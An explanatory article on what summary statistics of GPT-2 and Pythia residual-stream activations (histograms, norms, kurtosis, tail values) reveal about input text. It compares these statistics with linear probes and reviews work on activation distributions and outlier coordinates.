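# What summary statistics of transformer activations reveal about the input text

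## Residual streams, probes and what a summary throws away

A language model such as GPT-2 turns a text into long lists of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. Much research on the inner workings of these models is about what can be learned from the numbers alone, such as the language of the text, its topic, or whether a film review was favourable. Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the complete lists. A summary statistic keeps much less, perhaps only a list's largest number or its average. Which properties of the text can still be read from such a summary depends largely on what information it drops.

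### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words if the word is common and pieces of words otherwise. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "The man I saw yesterday", which the Pythia tokenizer splits into five tokens, entries 510, 637, 309, 3047 and 11066 of a fixed vocabulary. Each entry has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the token's residual stream starts as a copy of that vector. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, while Pythia introduces position only inside the layers.

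The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps for one token and to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and in GPT-style models it looks only to the left, so the stream of the first token cannot depend on anything that follows, while the stream of the last token can depend on the whole text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a running sum, here in slightly simpler notation:

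$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $k$, and $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the average length grew by a factor of 3.7 over the five layers studied in a Pythia model. A raw length is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer it came from.

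Most of the experiments on summary statistics use small models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. OpenAI trained GPT-2, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) lists its dimensions. The research group EleutherAI trained every size of Pythia on the same public data in the same order, and *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists the dimensions.

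| Models | Layers | Coordinates per vector | Values per token, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 9,216 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 24,576 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 1,280 | 46,080 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 |

Pythia-1B is wider than the others but shallower than three of them, so a larger model does not always have more layers. Some papers also count one extra layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 13 layers for Pythia-160M and 25 for Pythia-410M, which is consistent with counting the starting embeddings as a layer.

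A summary has to compress the 76,800 activation values that GPT-2 Small produces at a single layer for a 100-token text.

### Linear probes and their scores

A probe takes activations as input and predicts a property of the text, while the language model itself stays frozen. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general set-up. The commonest version is linear. For a yes-or-no property it computes

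$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is an offset and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of "yes". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels as well as they can. With more than two classes the probe has one set of weights per class and picks the class with the highest score. Geometrically, a two-class linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of vectors and names the class by the side on which a vector falls.

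A linear probe on GPT-2 Small has 769 adjustable numbers. Given a few hundred texts, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so researchers train it on one part of the data and score it on another, the test set. If each token counts as an example, all tokens from a text should go in the same part. Otherwise the probe may score well by recognising the text.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. F1 looks at one class at a time. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, with TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives:

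$$PR = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad RE = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot PR \cdot RE}{PR+RE}$$

Precision ($PR$) is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, and recall ($RE$) is the share of real cases it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off between yes and no. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 0.5.

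These numbers mean little without a baseline. Uniform guessing among $C$ classes has an average accuracy of $1/C$. Always naming the largest class gives an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data, which can be far higher. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) probed BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, for named-entity labels such as person or place. The probe reached 93.53% accuracy on 19 classes, where uniform guessing would get about 5%. But 86.09% of the tokens carry the same label, so the probe beat the largest-class baseline by only 7.44 percentage points. On the yes-or-no question of whether a token begins a phrase, a probe scored 85.12% against a largest class of 59.25%, a gain of 25.87 points, more than three times as large.

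How good a result looks also depends on the metric. A classifier that always predicts the largest entity class gets 86% accuracy but a macro F1 of roughly 0.05, because its F1 is zero for the other 18 classes.

### What gets lost

A summary of activation vectors can discard which coordinate a value came from, which token it came from, or everything except the component along one direction.

Histograms, the maximum, the mean and the norm all drop the coordinate. Shuffle the 768 numbers in a vector and these statistics stay the same, which makes them permutation-invariant. So are the moments, which describe the shape of a distribution. For a vector with $d$ coordinates $h_i$ and mean $m$, the norm and the moments above the mean are:

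$$\|h\| = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{var} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i-m)^2$$

$$\mathrm{skew} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i-m)^3}{\mathrm{var}^{3/2}}, \qquad \mathrm{kurt} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i-m)^4}{\mathrm{var}^2}$$

The norm is the length of the vector, and the variance is the spread of its values. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. Kurtosis rises with the weight of the tails. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, which some software subtracts from the result. Since $\|h\|^2 = d\,(\mathrm{var} + m^2)$, where $d$ is the number of values and $m$ is their mean, norm and variance carry almost the same information whenever the mean is close to zero. Doubling every value doubles the norm but does not change skewness or kurtosis.

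There is a theoretical reason to expect little from shape statistics such as the maximum and skewness. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream singles out its axes, so a feature of the text may lie along any direction. For example, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) both have norm 2 and mean 0.5, and a rotation that preserves the mean turns the first into the second. If a model's whole stream were rotated this way and its weights adjusted to match, it would make exactly the same predictions, but the maximum of this vector would fall from 2 to 1 and its skewness would change from about +1.15 to −1.15. Whether maxima and moments carry information in a real model therefore depends on how training happened to arrange its coordinates, and can only be determined by experiment.

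Pooling discards information about individual tokens. It takes the mean or maximum of each coordinate across the tokens' vectors, or keeps only the last vector. Gurnee and colleagues point out that after averaging over a sentence, a coordinate that responds to French nouns and one that responds to French verbs can both look like detectors of French.

A projection reduces the vector $h$ to one number, $u \cdot h$, where $u$ is a single direction. Reading one coordinate is the special case where $u$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe also reduces the vector to one number, but its direction is learned from labels, whereas a projection's direction is usually fixed beforehand. A popular choice is the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the vectors vary most. A few massive activations can produce large variation, so it need not reflect the text. *Massive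 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, PC1 accounts for 96.66% of the variance with the first token included and 3.89% without it.

Many summaries lose several of these things at once. For instance, recording only the largest activation across a whole text loses both its coordinate and its token.

### Two toy examples

Suppose every vector is an ordering of the four values 4, 1, 0 and −1. Class A contains the six vectors that start with 4, and class B contains the six that end with 4. A linear probe with weights (1, 0, 0, −1) and no offset subtracts the last coordinate from the first. It gives every vector in A a score of at least 3 and every vector in B a score of at most −3, so it separates the classes perfectly.

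Any permutation-invariant statistic is the same for all twelve vectors. Each has maximum 4, mean 1, norm 4.24, variance 3.5, skewness 0.69 and kurtosis 2, and their histograms are identical. No classifier built on these statistics can beat 50%, however flexible it is and however much data it gets, because its input is always the same.

A summary statistic can also separate classes that a linear probe cannot. Let class A consist of the six orderings of (1, 1, −1, −1) and class B of the six orderings of (3, 3, −3, −3). Each coordinate averages zero in both classes, and the negative of every vector is in the same class. A linear probe trained on all twelve vectors therefore gives each a probability of one half, and its AUROC is 0.5 for any choice of weights. (The off-centre rule "B if the first coordinate exceeds 2" labels nine of the twelve correctly, but no flat boundary labels them all correctly.)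 The variance is 1 for every vector in class A and 9 for every vector in class B, so a single threshold on variance separates the classes.

Variance succeeds here because it squares the coordinates, which a linear probe cannot do. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ran a related test on synthetic data. They hid two signs in vectors of 64 numbers and tested whether probes could detect if the signs were equal. A linear probe performed at chance, with 0.501 balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class). A quadratic probe, which can also multiply coordinates with each other, reached 1.000.

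A summary is a function of the full vector, so it cannot contain more information than the vector. A simple probe can still score higher on the summary, because the summary can put the information into a form that the probe can use.

A summary can also give the probe less to overfit. Lee and Kondor used 60 scores computed from Pythia-410M's activations to test whether a subject and a verb agree in number. A full quadratic probe on those scores got an AUROC of 0.872, though it was nearly perfect on the training data. A restricted probe, built around a single product of two weighted sums, got 0.955, even though it is a special case of the full one.

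### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A good score on the test set shows that a property can be read from the activations, provided control experiments rule out that the probe learned to compute the property itself. This finding is modest in one sense because, as *Before the Choice* (2026) observes, activations hold nothing that is absent from the input, so the interesting part is the form the information takes. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov attributes this problem to the procedure, since the probe is trained separately from the model and the model's own task plays no part in the probe's result.

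Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can read by removing some of it from the model's final representations. Deleting the directions that encode coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.12% to 61.92%, while deleting equally many random directions cut it only to 89.65%. A probe had identified where phrases begin with 85.12% accuracy, but deleting the directions that encode this barely changed word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. They suggest that the model may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

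Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) later showed, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, that the removal method also damages unrelated information, which weakens conclusions drawn from a large drop in accuracy. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but extra damage should have lowered accuracy, so the finding of no drop looks fairly safe. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that not all of the plural features on nouns in the small model Pythia-70M affect the verb when altered.

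The architecture gives a reason for caution about norm and variance, because GPT-2 and Pythia normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this step that subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. This turns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, 3, −3, −3) into the same vector, so the next block receives identical inputs even though a threshold on the variance separates the two perfectly. Length can still matter indirectly, because the block then adds the same output to both vectors, which changes the direction of the shorter one more.

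## The shape of activation distributions in GPT-2 and Pythia

A histogram of activation values, without their coordinates, contains everything a permutation-invariant statistic can use. If the histogram were always Gaussian, only its mean and variance could change with the text. Researchers broadly agree that its middle is roughly Gaussian in GPT-2 and Pythia, but their descriptions of the tails differ considerably.

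### A bell curve with outliers

The discussion started with *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey by Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor of the AI safety company Conjecture. They plotted all the residual stream values from a token sequence, taken at one point in the model, in a single histogram. In GPT-2 Medium it looked like a bell curve both in the first block and at layer 10, so they called the activations "nearly Gaussian". A few values lay far out on the tails. They noted that setting these outliers to zero makes the model's predictions much worse, but they did not know why.

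Millidge and Winsor partly attribute the bell shape to the central limit theorem. A sum of many small, roughly independent terms has a nearly Gaussian distribution, almost regardless of how each term is distributed. By layer 10 of GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream contains the sum of about 20 attention and MLP outputs, each itself a weighted sum of many numbers. They found this puzzling because so much mixing should destroy information, yet the model clearly preserves a lot of detail about the text.

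They also plotted the first 64 coordinates of the first 64 tokens of a text in GPT-2 Small. Two coordinates, one positive and one negative, stood out repeatedly across tokens and blocks, so at least some of the outliers occur in fixed coordinates.

These conclusions are all based on looking at plots. The survey shows a handful of them and reports no test of how well a Gaussian fits the activations.

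### Exponential tails

Readers objected in the comments under Conjecture's post. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger tried fitting curves to the published histograms and found that exponential decay fitted well and Gaussians did not, even with the outliers ignored. Roger took this as evidence against the picture behind the central-limit argument, in which a language model is a collection of small independent heuristics. Another commenter had found in unpublished work that activation tails fall off at a rate between $e^{-x^2}$ and $e^{-x}$, usually closer to $e^{-x}$, and suggested the logistic distribution:

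$$f(x) = \frac{e^{-x/s}}{s\,(1+e^{-x/s})^2}$$

The logistic distribution looks much like a Gaussian near its centre. Further out, its density falls by a factor of about 6 with each additional standard deviation. A Gaussian's density falls faster and faster, dropping by a factor of 90 between four and five standard deviations. The t-distribution has even heavier tails than the logistic. Its density is proportional to $(1+x^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom, and it approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows.

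The difference matters for any statistic that depends on extreme values. The table gives the expected number of extreme values for a 100-token text at one layer of GPT-2 Small, if all 76,800 values followed the same distribution.

| Distribution | Beyond 4 standard deviations | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5 | 0.0002 | 3 |
| Logistic | 108 | 3 | 4.2 |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 474 | 146 | infinite |

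A third commenter proposed that the histogram is a mixture in which each natural class of things produces its own Gaussian. Many Gaussians with similar centres add up to a curve with fat tails and a few apparent outliers. Someone replied that enough Gaussians can imitate any curve, so the proposal explains little unless the classes are specified. The replies did not settle what the classes are, but the kurtosis experiments below suggest that the coordinates of the residual stream are good candidates.

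In February 2023, Conjecture came to agree in part with its critics. It described the distribution of GPT-2's activations as between Gaussian and logistic, and reported that the residual stream activations of a small Pythia model come to look logistic within the first few thousand training steps.

Dotzel, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Students*, compared Gaussian and t-distribution fits across 30 neural networks while designing number formats for compressed models. For GPT-2's activations, the best t-distribution had 7.2 degrees of freedom on average, which implies a kurtosis of about 4.9, not far from the logistic distribution's 4.2. It fitted clearly better than the best Gaussian, reducing the largest gap between the cumulative curves of data and fit by 0.097. But they fed the model random inputs instead of real text and measured activations at its linear layers, so this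 is only indirect evidence about the residual stream.

Work on larger models still describes many activations as roughly Gaussian. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) describes activations entering the attention and MLP blocks of Llama-3-8B as Gaussian-like, and those inside the blocks as closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. *Expected Attention* (2025) reports roughly Gaussian activations with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Both papers use the shape of the distribution to run models more efficiently, and for that the bulk of the values probably matters more than the exact form of the tails.

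### Levinson's fits

In November 2024 Matt Levinson repeated the analysis on six models: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B. Levinson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences, each about one of ten subjects, such as economics or American football, and with one of twelve attributes, such as "in Japanese", "in all lower case" or an angry tone. The dataset has 200 sentences for each of the 120 subject-attribute pairs, or 24,000 in total.

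For each model, layer and pair, Levinson pooled the residual stream values and checked which of several standard distributions fitted them best. This gave 6,240 best fits for the Pythia models and 8,640 for GPT-2. In Pythia, the logistic and two related distributions with similar tails, the generalized logistic and the hyperbolic secant, usually fitted best. In GPT-2, the t-distribution was the best fit much more often.

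| Best-fitting distribution | Pythia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, generalized logistic or hyperbolic secant | 85% | 42% or 63% |
| t with few degrees of freedom | 7.4% | 37% |
| Generalized normal or crystal ball | 4.7% | not given |
| Unaccounted for | 2.9% | 21% or 0% |

The GPT-2 column has two readings because a sentence in Levinson's text is unclear. After giving 37% to the t-distribution, Levinson writes that the "other 63%" were best fit by the logistic group "67% of the time". This could mean 67% of the remaining 63%, which is 42% of all fits and leaves 21% without a label, or one of the two numbers could be a mistake and the logistic group took the whole remainder. It can't mean 67% of all fits, since that and 37% add up to more than 100%. The logistic group comes first on both readings, but on the first it leads the t-distribution by only about five percentage points.

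The Pythia figures have smaller problems. Levinson says the remaining 15% split evenly between lighter and heavier tails, but the shares given are 4.7% and 7.4%. The lighter group also includes the crystal ball distribution, which is odd because that distribution has a Gaussian centre and a heavy power-law tail on one side. It is unclear whether the 85% figure weights every fit equally. If it does, Pythia-410M carries almost half the weight, because it has 24 of the 52 layers.

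The last layer of Pythia-160M is a notable exception. Its values form two nearly symmetrical humps, unlike any of these distributions. Levinson does not explain why.

These results make a pure Gaussian very unlikely for the pooled values, but they are weaker evidence for the logistic in particular. "Best" only means better than the other candidates, Levinson does not state the criterion used to judge it, and the generalized logistic has an extra parameter that helps it fit. The thousands of fits are also not independent tests. The 120 distributions at a given layer come from the same coordinates of the same model, so one peculiarity of that layer can show up in all of them.

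### Secondary peaks

Levinson also found small bumps on both sides of the main peak. To locate them, Levinson first smoothed the data with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve $K$ of width $b$ on each of the $n$ values and adds them up:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\right)$$

A standard peak-finding routine then searched the smoothed curve. A narrow $b$ turns random clusters of values in the sparse tails into peaks, while a wide $b$ erases real peaks. Levinson chose settings that were more likely to miss a real peak than to produce a false one.

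Some models had more peaks on the left and others more on the right. The number on the left tended to fall with depth, while the number on the right stayed fairly constant. In GPT-2 Medium, the leftmost peak's typical distance from the centre differed between early and later layers. Japanese sentences produced the clearest peaks in all the models, especially in early layers, although Levinson judged this by eye. Levinson suggested that the models might keep separate computational channels for Japanese. This cannot be tested from the histograms, because they do not record which coordinates the peaks came from.

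### Why coordinates are not interchangeable

The architecture alone suggests that all coordinates behave alike, which would make pooling them harmless. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested whether they do, using a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic with 1,280 coordinates per vector.

Elhage and colleagues' test uses kurtosis. Suppose the model represents each feature of the text along a random direction. Such a direction can be generated by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and then rescaling the vector. The coordinates of each feature's vector are therefore distributed like a Gaussian sample, and so are the coordinates of a sum of these vectors. The 1,280 values in a single token's vector should then have a kurtosis of 3, apart from sampling error. The researchers reduced this error by averaging over many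 tokens.

Elhage and colleagues measured a kurtosis far above 3 in the activation vectors. When they multiplied the same vectors by a fixed random rotation, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. This second result is mainly a check that the measure works, since a random rotation spreads nearly any vector evenly over the coordinates. Together, the results show that the heavy tails depend on the model's own coordinate axes. But Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the coordinates are interchangeable.

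Counting outliers gave a similar result. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded the cut-off of 6 in absolute value at least once in 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues first replaced the normalization step with a version that treats all directions alike, but the tails stayed as heavy as before. They then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models performed essentially as well as the original, but their residual streams had a kurtosis close to 3. That left Adam, the usual training algorithm, as the most likely cause, because it scales the updates to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special.

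*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) supports this with GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters trained for the study. In one set-up, training with Adam gave a kurtosis of 140. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale updates in this way, gave 3.2, or 5.0 with momentum. The model trained with stochastic gradient descent and momentum predicted text slightly better than the Adam model, but it had trained eight times longer.

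Adam may not be the only cause of the outliers. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced them while keeping an Adam-type optimizer, by removing the normalization layers and making some further changes to keep training stable. To measure outliers, they compute the typical size of each coordinate across many inputs, then take the kurtosis of these sizes over coordinates. This kurtosis rises during training in publicly released models, including Pythia, which means that some coordinates become consistently larger than the rest across inputs.

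This changes how to read a pooled histogram, which is the average of $d$ separate distributions, one per coordinate:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x)$$

The central limit theorem, where it applies, concerns a single $f_i$ across many texts. The average of the $f_i$ need not be Gaussian even if every $f_i$ is. For example, if all coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half of 2.1, the pooled values have a kurtosis of about 4.2, the same as a logistic distribution. The logistic fits in Pythia are therefore compatible with Gaussian coordinates of different widths, and do not by themselves refute the central-limit argument.

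A single coordinate can have a much larger effect on kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues derive the kurtosis of a vector of standard Gaussian coordinates with a large constant added to one of them. For 768 coordinates and a constant of 20, their formula gives about 92. A histogram of that vector would still look like a bell curve with one outlier, so a vector can be described as nearly Gaussian even when its kurtosis is far above 3.

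The rotated models also suggest a limit on what histograms can show about text. A histogram discards the order of a vector's values, so if those values look like a sample from a Gaussian with mean zero, only their spread can vary, and that is equivalent to the norm. In a rotated model, a method that infers the topic or language from the shape of the tails should therefore lose nearly all its signal beyond the norm, even though the model predicts text as well as the original. Nobody appears to have tested this.

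### How shifted coordinates produce peaks

The secondary peaks may have the same origin. Take 768 coordinates, all Gaussian, with these means and standard deviations:

| Number of coordinates | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 760 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −7 | 0.5 |

The pooled density is 0.395 at zero, falls to 0.00013 at 4, then rises to 0.0052 at 6, about 40 times its value at 4. On the left, it is again 0.00013 at −4 and rises to 0.0031 at −7. So the histogram has a small peak on each side, much like the ones Levinson describes. These peaks are nearly invisible at full scale but obvious after zooming in. The pooled kurtosis is 10.7, but no individual coordinate has heavy tails or two peaks, and the eight shifted coordinates may differ from the others only in their level.

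Even one shifted coordinate could be enough. With one vector per sentence, a pair's 200 sentences give 153,600 values in GPT-2 Small, 200 from each coordinate. If one coordinate stays near the same extreme value across the sentences, its 200 values form a cluster in an otherwise almost empty part of the tail.

Real models have such coordinates, including the two in the GPT-2 Small plot. Kaul and colleagues found that outliers in pretrained GPT-2 Medium occur in the same coordinates at all token positions, whatever the text. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs, with Pythia-12B, the largest Pythia model, as an example.

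These peaks can still carry information about the text. If the five coordinates in the example had a mean of 7 for Japanese and 6 for English, the right-hand peak would move, and a histogram would be enough to tell the languages apart. A linear probe could use the same shift directly. If the peaks are more distinct for Japanese, some coordinates may move further from the centre or vary less between tokens or sentences.

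Levinson's analysis cannot separate these possibilities because it ignores coordinates and treats each value as an independent draw, as Levinson's later post *Activation magnitudes matter on their own* states. Recording the coordinate of every value in a peak would help considerably. If the same few coordinates fill the peak in every sentence, shifted means are the likely explanation, whereas a code that used extreme values regardless of coordinate should draw on many coordinates.

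### The missing outliers

Levinson saw no isolated outliers in any of the GPT-2 models, although Millidge and Winsor had found them in the same family. This may be because the two analyses used different tokens, but Levinson does not say which token positions went into the fits.

The earlier survey pooled whole sequences, so it included the first token, which in GPT-2 often has by far the largest values. Levinson may have used a single vector per sentence. The later post, which uses the same dataset, mentions "many hundreds of activation values per layer" for a sentence. That fits one vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers much better than the more than 11,000 numbers that 15 tokens would give. A vector from the last token would exclude the first token's extremes, but an average over tokens would probably still show them, since a value of 3,000 at the first of 15 tokens adds 200 to the mean.

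Leaving out the first token would not remove every outlier, because the outlying coordinates in GPT-2 Small and Medium also appear at later tokens. The two analyses may be describing the same values differently for these coordinates. In a histogram of one text, a coordinate that stays at an unusual value appears as a few isolated points. Pooling 200 sentences and smoothing the result turns those points into a small peak, and Levinson suggests that apparent outliers can be minor peaks. Fitting the same sentences with and without their first tokens would show how much of the disagreement comes from token position.

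## Predicting text properties from extreme values alone

Japanese sentences produced the clearest side peaks in Levinson's histograms, which suggests that a classifier could recognise Japanese from a histogram without knowing which value came from which coordinate. In January 2025 Levinson tested this kind of classifier on the same six models and the same 24,000 generated sentences. It identified a sentence's subject and attribute more accurately than chance. In four of the six models, it was even more accurate when given only the values in the tails.

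### How the classifier scores a sentence

Levinson used 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for testing. Each of the 120 subject-attribute pairs has 160 training sentences and 40 test sentences, for a total of 4,800 test sentences.

For every model, layer and pair, Levinson pooled the activation values of the training sentences and smoothed them into a density curve with kernel density estimation, the method also used to locate the side peaks. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it has 1,440 density curves. If each sentence contributes one vector per layer, each curve is estimated from 160 × 768 = 122,880 values.

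A test sentence then gets one score for each pair of a subject $s$ and an attribute $a$. In slightly simplified notation:

$$LL(s,a) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\log\left(p_{\ell,s,a}(x_{\ell,i}) + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $x_{\ell,i}$ is the sentence's $i$-th activation value at layer $\ell$, and $p_{\ell,s,a}$ is the density curve for that layer and pair. The small constant $\varepsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a value falls where the training data had none. A pair gets a high score if the sentence's values lie where that pair's training values were common, and the classifier picks the pair with the highest score.

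Levinson also scored subjects and attributes separately. If the classifier labels a lower-case sentence about economics as a lower-case sentence about American football, it gets the attribute right and the subject wrong.

Adding up log densities is the correct way to combine evidence if all the values are independent draws from the same curve. They aren't, but the sum still has a simple meaning. Let $q$ be the sentence's own histogram at one layer, with narrow bins, and let $n$ be the number of values in it. Ignoring $\varepsilon$,

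$$\sum_i \log p(x_i) \approx -n\left[H(q) + D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right]$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the sentence, so it is the same for every pair. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how badly the curve $p$ fits the histogram $q$. The classifier therefore picks the pair whose curve best fits the sentence's histogram, or the pair with the best total fit when there are several layers.

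The tails-only version uses only values in the small side peaks. Their number varies from sentence to sentence, so at each layer Levinson took the mean of the log densities instead of their sum. A layer with too few tail values gets a fixed score of $\log \varepsilon$. Levinson describes the cut-off both as a minimum of three values and as a rule that applies to "three or fewer", so it is unclear whether a layer with exactly three gets the fixed score.

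### A worked example

Suppose a model has one layer and ten coordinates, and the only possible pairs are economics in Japanese and economics in lower case. The sentence is Japanese, and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. All the numbers are invented.

| Values in the sentence | Density, Japanese | Density, lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Six near the centre | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Two near 6 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
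| Two near −7 | 0.0030 | 0.0025 |

With all ten values, the score for Japanese is

$$6\log 0.30 + 2\log 0.0040 + 2\log 0.0030 = -29.89$$

and the same sum for lower case is −29.73. Lower case wins by about 0.15, which is a mistake. Each central value favours lower case only slightly, but there are six of them.

The tails-only version uses the last two rows. The mean log density is −5.67 for Japanese and −5.90 for lower case, so Japanese wins.

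Now suppose the sentence had only two tail values. Both pairs would get $\log \varepsilon$, or −13.8, and this layer could not distinguish them.

### The scores

Using only tail values raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and in Pythia-1B. It failed almost entirely in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Japanese was the easiest attribute to recognise, with very high F1 scores across the models. Spanish and all-capitals text came next, with moderately high scores. Subjects were harder to recognise, and none stood out as Japanese did, but many of their F1 scores were between 0.2 and 0.35.

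Uniform guessing gives an F1 of about 0.10 for subjects and 0.083 for attributes. A single class needs a higher baseline, because a classifier can raise its F1 on one class just by predicting that class often. If it labels every sentence "effective altruism", it gets a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10 for that subject, so its F1 is 0.18. When the classes are equally common, no rule that ignores the sentence can be expected to do better than this on any class.

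| | Subject | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 12 |
| F1 from uniform guessing | 0.10 | 0.083 |
| Highest F1 for one class without looking at the sentence | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Gain from using tail values only, four models | 0.03 | 0.06 |

This matters because Levinson's classifier wrongly assigned texts from many different subject-attribute pairs to certain pairs, which Levinson calls prediction sinks. These sinks appeared in every model. Effective altruism and American football had the highest subject scores, and Levinson thinks that this is partly because they were sinks. But a subject F1 between 0.2 and 0.35 is above 0.18, so predicting some classes too often cannot alone explain it. The sinks were also much weaker in the tails-only version, so its higher average probably doesn't come from predicting a few classes more often.

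### How large the sampling error is

Levinson gives no error bars, but the size of the test set allows a rough estimate. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, derive large-sample formulas for this purpose. For one class, their method reduces to

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{F1\,(1-F1)\,(2-F1)}{N_{\text{true}}+N_{\text{pred}}}}$$

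where $N_{\text{true}}$ is the number of test sentences in the class and $N_{\text{pred}}$ is the number that the classifier puts there. Each subject has 480 test sentences. If the classifier also names it 480 times and its F1 is 0.25, the standard error is 0.018 and the 95% interval is about ±0.036. So in a single model, a subject with an F1 of 0.25 is clearly above guessing, but it is not clearly easier to recognise than one with 0.22.

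The average over subjects is more precise. If all ten subjects have an F1 of 0.25 and the errors are spread evenly, Takahashi and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of about 0.006. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.009 if the two runs made independent errors. The gains of 0.03 and 0.06 are more than three and six times that, respectively. The real standard error is probably smaller, since both runs used the same test sentences and Levinson averaged over four models.

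However, these formulas treat test sentences as independent. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, which gives another way to compute intervals for F1, explicitly makes the same assumption. A language model that writes 200 sentences on one subject in one style is likely to repeat itself. If the 4,800 sentences provided only as much information as 1,200 independent ones, the standard errors would double. The gain for attributes would still be more than three standard errors in a single model, but the gain for subjects would be less than two.

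Repetition would probably not inflate the scores by much, because Levinson's curves combine 160 sentences and one near-copy hardly changes them. A probe with hundreds of weights, by contrast, can memorise a training sentence and recognise its near-copy in the test set.

A more serious problem is that the average gains include only the four models where the tails-only version worked. If the other two each lost more than 0.06 in subject F1, the average change across all six would be negative. For attributes, the threshold is a loss of 0.12 each. The tails-only version "failed almost entirely" in both models, so it was probably worse on average across the six.

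### Japanese, Spanish and capital letters

The classifier scores best on properties that simple programs can detect without a language model. One line of code could find Japanese characters or check that a sentence is in all capitals, and either test would be nearly perfect. Levinson did not compare the classifier with such a baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the histograms reflect how the model handles a language or just the different input tokens.

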